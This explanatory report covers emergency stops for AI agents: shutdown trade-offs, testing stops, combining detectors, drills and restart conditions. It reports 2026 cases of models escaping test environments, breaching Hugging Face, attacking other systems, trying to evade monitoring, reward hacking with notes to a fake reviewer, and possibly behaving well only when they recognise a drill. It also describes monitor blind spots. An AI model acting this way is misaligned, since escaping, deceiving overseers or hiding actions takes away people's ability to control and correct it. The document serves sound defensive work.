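An orderly shutdown gives a dangerous agent more time to do harm. Suppose the shutdown takes 20 minutes and a dangerous agent would do 10 units of harm a minute, or 200 in total. Cutting power immediately would prevent this harm but do 40 units of extra damage through lost data and interrupted services. The immediate cut is then better if the chance that the agent is dangerous is above 20 percent.

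Suppose the operator disconnects the network first, which prevents 90 percent of the harm. Only 20 units of harm remain, less than the 40 that the immediate cut would cause, so the orderly shutdown is better even if the agent is certainly dangerous. If the operator expects the disconnection to prevent only half of the harm, the threshold is 40 percent.

A sudden cut is therefore justified mainly when nobody can isolate the agent from the network, or when it controls machinery inside the building. It is also justified if the agent might notice an orderly shutdown and use the time to escape or destroy evidence. In each case, the people ordering the cut need to know where the agent is running and be able to disconnect the backup supply too.

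The effect on the grid is seldom a good reason to avoid cutting power to a single data centre. Losing 100 MW of demand would initially raise the frequency of the 600 GW grid in the earlier example by about 0.001 Hz a second. Cutting off a whole cluster of data centres is much riskier, because it could remove thousands of megawatts of demand at once and cause a wider blackout that leaves hospitals and water pumps without power. If officials don't know which building the agent is in, shutting down a region to be sure of stopping it could do more harm than the agent would.

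## Testing the measures and restarting safely

An emergency stop that nobody has used for a year may no longer work, and everyday operation would not reveal this. Industrial plants address this with proof tests, in which engineers trigger the shutdown equipment at set intervals and check that it brings the process to a safe state.

### How often to test a stop

Suppose a shutdown function develops a hidden failure λ times a year on average, and engineers test it every T years. Just after a test, the function works. The chance that it has failed since then grows steadily to about λT just before the next test, so on average it is about

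λT ÷ 2

The average probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety function fails when someone needs it. It is about λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. With 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one every 50 years, the probability is 1 percent with yearly testing and 0.25 percent with quarterly testing. The formula assumes that λT is small, that each test finds every failure and that engineers repair failures immediately.

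Real tests miss some failures. Plant engineers, for example, often test a safety valve by closing it only part of the way, to avoid halting production. Suppose this partial test finds 90 percent of failures, and the rest stay hidden until a complete test every ten years. With yearly partial tests, the probability that the valve fails when needed is 1.9 percent, with 0.9 percent from failures the partial test can find and 1 percent from those it can't. Quarterly partial tests reduce the total only to about 1.2 percent. Ending an idle agent's process is also a partial test, because it doesn't show whether the agent's helpers and scheduled tasks would stop too.

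Unlike a valve, which corrodes with time, a software stop is more likely to fail because somebody changed something. For example, an engineer might give an agent a new tool with its own access key and forget to add the key to the list that the stop cancels. If a company makes 100 changes a year and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking the stop, the expected rate is again 0.02 failures a year. An automatic test after every change would find most of these failures within minutes. Lu calls for rechecking safety controls whenever the relevant configuration changes. Tests at fixed intervals are still necessary, because passwords expire and suppliers change their systems without telling anyone.

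### Combining detectors

A working emergency stop also needs something to trigger it. Suppose each detector misses 1 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of harmless tasks, and the detectors' errors are independent.

| The system stops a task when | Dangers missed | Harmless tasks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its only detector raises an alarm | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two does | 0.01% | About 4% |
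| Both of two do | About 2% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three do | About 0.03% | About 0.12% |

If a company's agents carry out 10,000 harmless tasks and 10 dangerous ones a day, stopping a task when either of two alarms goes off produces about 400 false stops a day and misses one dangerous task in roughly three years. Requiring both alarms reduces the false stops to 4 a day but misses a dangerous task every five days. Adding a third alarm and requiring any two of the three produces 12 false stops a day and misses about one dangerous task a year. That is a good compromise for many systems, although a company might accept 400 false stops a day if one missed dangerous task could be catastrophic and a stopped task can resume in seconds.

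Detectors can also work in a chain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which can alert people. This resembles the rule that both detectors must agree, because a danger gets through if any stage dismisses it. If each of three stages missed 1 percent of the dangers that reach it, the chain would miss almost 3 percent. The early stages should therefore raise alarms readily, and later stages should reject the false alarms.

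### When detectors share a fault

The low figures in the table hold only if the detectors fail independently. Suppose half of each detector's misses come from a shared blind spot. All three then miss the same 0.5 percent of dangers, so the two-of-three rule misses about 0.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Adding a fourth detector with the same blind spot would not catch those dangers.

Similar AI models are especially likely to share blind spots, since their developers may have trained them on much of the same text or built them from the same base model. An agent that falsifies a log also misleads every detector that reads it. Tomašev and colleagues expect layers of defence to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated, and Lu warns that agreement among supervisors does not establish safety. A company can reduce the overlap by making one of the three detectors a fixed rule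 about network traffic, which needs neither a language model nor the agent's log. It should also test all its detectors on the same cases and count how often they fail together, since their separate miss rates don't show this.

The people who review alarms are part of the detection system. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 5 percent of real alarms, about 5 percent of dangers get through even when the detectors catch every one.

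OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. But its target for issuing an alert is within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something, so an agent could act for an hour. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations is much faster. When it flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could use automatic blocking for actions that do harm in seconds and the 30-minute rule for those that take longer.

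### A drill programme

Testing each part separately does not show whether the whole response works, so the drills below use the real stop, the real staff and, as far as possible, the real workload.

| Drill | How to run it | Faults it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at random points | Let a program choose the moment, including the middle of a payment or file transfer | Half-done transactions, helpers that carry on |
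| Lose the control channel | Block the network and passwords that engineers normally use, then order a stop | A stop command that needs the system it is meant to stop |
| Fail the fallback | Stop the main system, then make its substitute unavailable | Plans that work only if nothing else goes wrong |
| Roll back with live data | Restore the old version beside the current one and give it a copy of today's records | Formats it misreads, old weaknesses |

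Random timing matters because a dangerous moment can be brief. If an agent spends 5 percent of its time between debiting one account and crediting another, one random stop has a 5 percent chance of falling in that gap, and about 60 stops give a 95 percent chance that at least one will. Engineers can run most of these tests on a copy of the service with imaginary money, then a few on the live service at a quiet hour, with someone ready to end the drill. They should not run them on a system that keeps patients alive unless a fallback has already taken over.

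Each drill should produce four measurements:

- Time to safe state, from the order to the moment an independent check finds that nothing is still running. The company should compare the longest time, not the average, with how long people can do without the system.
- Unfinished actions, counted an hour later and again the next day.
- Peak severity during the drill.
- Recovery time, up to the point where the service is working normally and staff have cleared the backlog.

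Suppose 59 of the 60 stops in a drill reach a safe state within 20 seconds, and the last takes 14 minutes because a helper agent was in the middle of a long job. If people can do without the system for only five minutes, that last stop is a failure, even though the average is under 34 seconds and would meet almost any target.

A capable agent may recognise a drill and behave unusually well. Lu recommends monitoring that sends its findings to people through a separate channel and never back to the agent, although the agent may still guess that it is in a drill. Staff can also behave better when they expect a drill, so some drills should be held at night without notice. If a company trains later models on data from these drills, it should label the stops as drills.

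### Tests published in 2026

Benchmarks such as SREGym and SRE-Marathon measure how well AI agents repair a broken cloud service, but not how cleanly operators can stop an agent. In a test closer to a drill, OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its expanded monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the point where they had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers already knew what the attack looked like, and recorded agents cannot react to an attempt to stop them.

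A real incident in September 2026 gave a better test, when a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results measure detection, so they would cover only the first part of the time to safe state in a drill.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to attack their own test environment beforehand. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The attack takes place without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Evaluators must also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for a way round an impossible task.

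An ordinary model may never misbehave in a way that properly tests an emergency stop. For research on the causes of misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get round monitoring. Developers could use a similar model in drills, with every tool simulated, as Anthropic's were, to test whether their detectors and stops work against an agent that resists them.

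### Conditions for restarting

Starting again should take more deliberation than stopping. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make it possible to do so. An AI service needs the same separation, with five conditions between the reset and the restart:

1. Engineers understand the cause or have contained it. If they don't know why an agent attacked a server, they may still be able to run it safely on a network with no connection to any server that matters.
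2. Someone has checked the configuration, as Lu requires, and inspected any saved notes or schedules that the agent will reuse.
3. The agent gets new permissions, limited to what its next task needs. Reactivating the old keys would also restore access for any forgotten helper that still holds them.
4. Operators raise the load in steps, with a limit at each step that sends them back to the one before.
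5. A named person approves the restart in writing. This should not be the manager whose deadline depends on it.

If a fault was rare, a trial in which it doesn't appear is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the fault used to appear once every ten days on average. Even if the repair did nothing, there is a 90 percent chance of one day without the fault and a 37 percent chance of ten such days in a row. If engineers were 70 percent confident in the repair, ten days without the fault should raise their confidence to about 86 percent, and thirty days to about 98 percent.

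Recreating the conditions that set off the fault is much quicker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. After the Hugging Face break-in, it gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with tempting targets outside the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and the newer Astra did so in none. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests were run. None in 20 would still be consistent with a true rate of about 14 percent, and none in 300 with about 1 percent.

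If training caused the fault, restarting from a checkpoint will reproduce it unless the developer changes the training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer" and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had taught them.

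### OpenAI and Anthropic after their pauses

Both companies paused work in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into real systems during tests, then resumed it one part at a time.

OpenAI first suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then judged each kind of work separately. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure environments, which was sensible because it needed that research to judge the rest. Reinforcement learning on models meant for release stopped for two weeks. OpenAI delayed the largest planned run until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place, and delayed some smaller experimental runs longer.

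About three weeks after that restart, a model reached the internet in the September incident. OpenAI's new isolation had left a gap, but its monitoring, also strengthened before the restart, caught the breach quickly. The company paused again for 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it then had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may still exist.

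Anthropic paused tests of hacking ability on unreleased models, along with its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, then attacks by its own agents and no internet access | A classifier that blocks escapes, stronger isolation, and commitments from outside evaluators |
| Work that stayed paused longer | The largest training run and some experimental ones | High-risk environments awaiting a manual review or a better classifier |
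| Outside checks | METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses but had not verified the repairs | Planned an independent review with METR |

Anthropic resumed most of this work before it had finished investigating why its models misbehaved, so it was relying on containment. That can be reasonable if the containment is good, but Anthropic should then keep tighter limits than it would if it understood the cause. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

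Anthropic had set a clearer condition that spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems ranging from rewards for cheating to broken tasks. Each one that needed fixing had to pass a new certification before it could return. An outsider could check this condition by asking for a repaired environment's certificate. "Stronger monitoring" is harder to check because it has no stated pass mark.

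METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, reported in October on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The public must rely on OpenAI's claim until someone outside the company repeats the attack and sees it fail.

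Neither company's August account names the person who approved a restart. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, requires a safety review before a model advances to its next stage. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A firmer rule would specify which restarts must go to the committee, because a company that loses money while paused has a reason to find its own safeguards adequate.

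### An assessor's checklist

Companies in safety-critical industries often have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a longer-term goal. An assessor could ask for the same kind of evidence about emergency measures.

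| Item to check | Evidence that would satisfy it |
| --- | --- |
| Every operating mode has a safe state | A list of functions, how long people can do without each, and measured handover times |
| The stop still works | Results of a full test since the last relevant change, including earlier failures and their repairs |
| It works in the middle of a task | Records of at least 60 random stops, with every unfinished action and how staff closed it |
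| It works when normal controls don't | A timed stop with the usual network and passwords blocked |
| The fallback can carry the load | A day of real work through the fallback, with error rates on difficult cases |
| The old version can read current data | A trial rollback on recent records, followed by current safety tests |
| Detectors don't share a blind spot | Results for all detectors on the same cases, with a count of joint failures |
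| Someone on duty may order a stop | A signed authorisation and the result of an unannounced night drill |
| Restarting has conditions | The record of a past restart or a rehearsal, showing the cause, saved state, permissions, load steps and approver |
| Repairs worked | An outside tester's report of repeating the original failure after the repair |

The assessor should also choose one drill and ask to watch it that day, because a company can prepare its records for an assessment much more easily than it can prepare for a stop at a moment the assessor picks.
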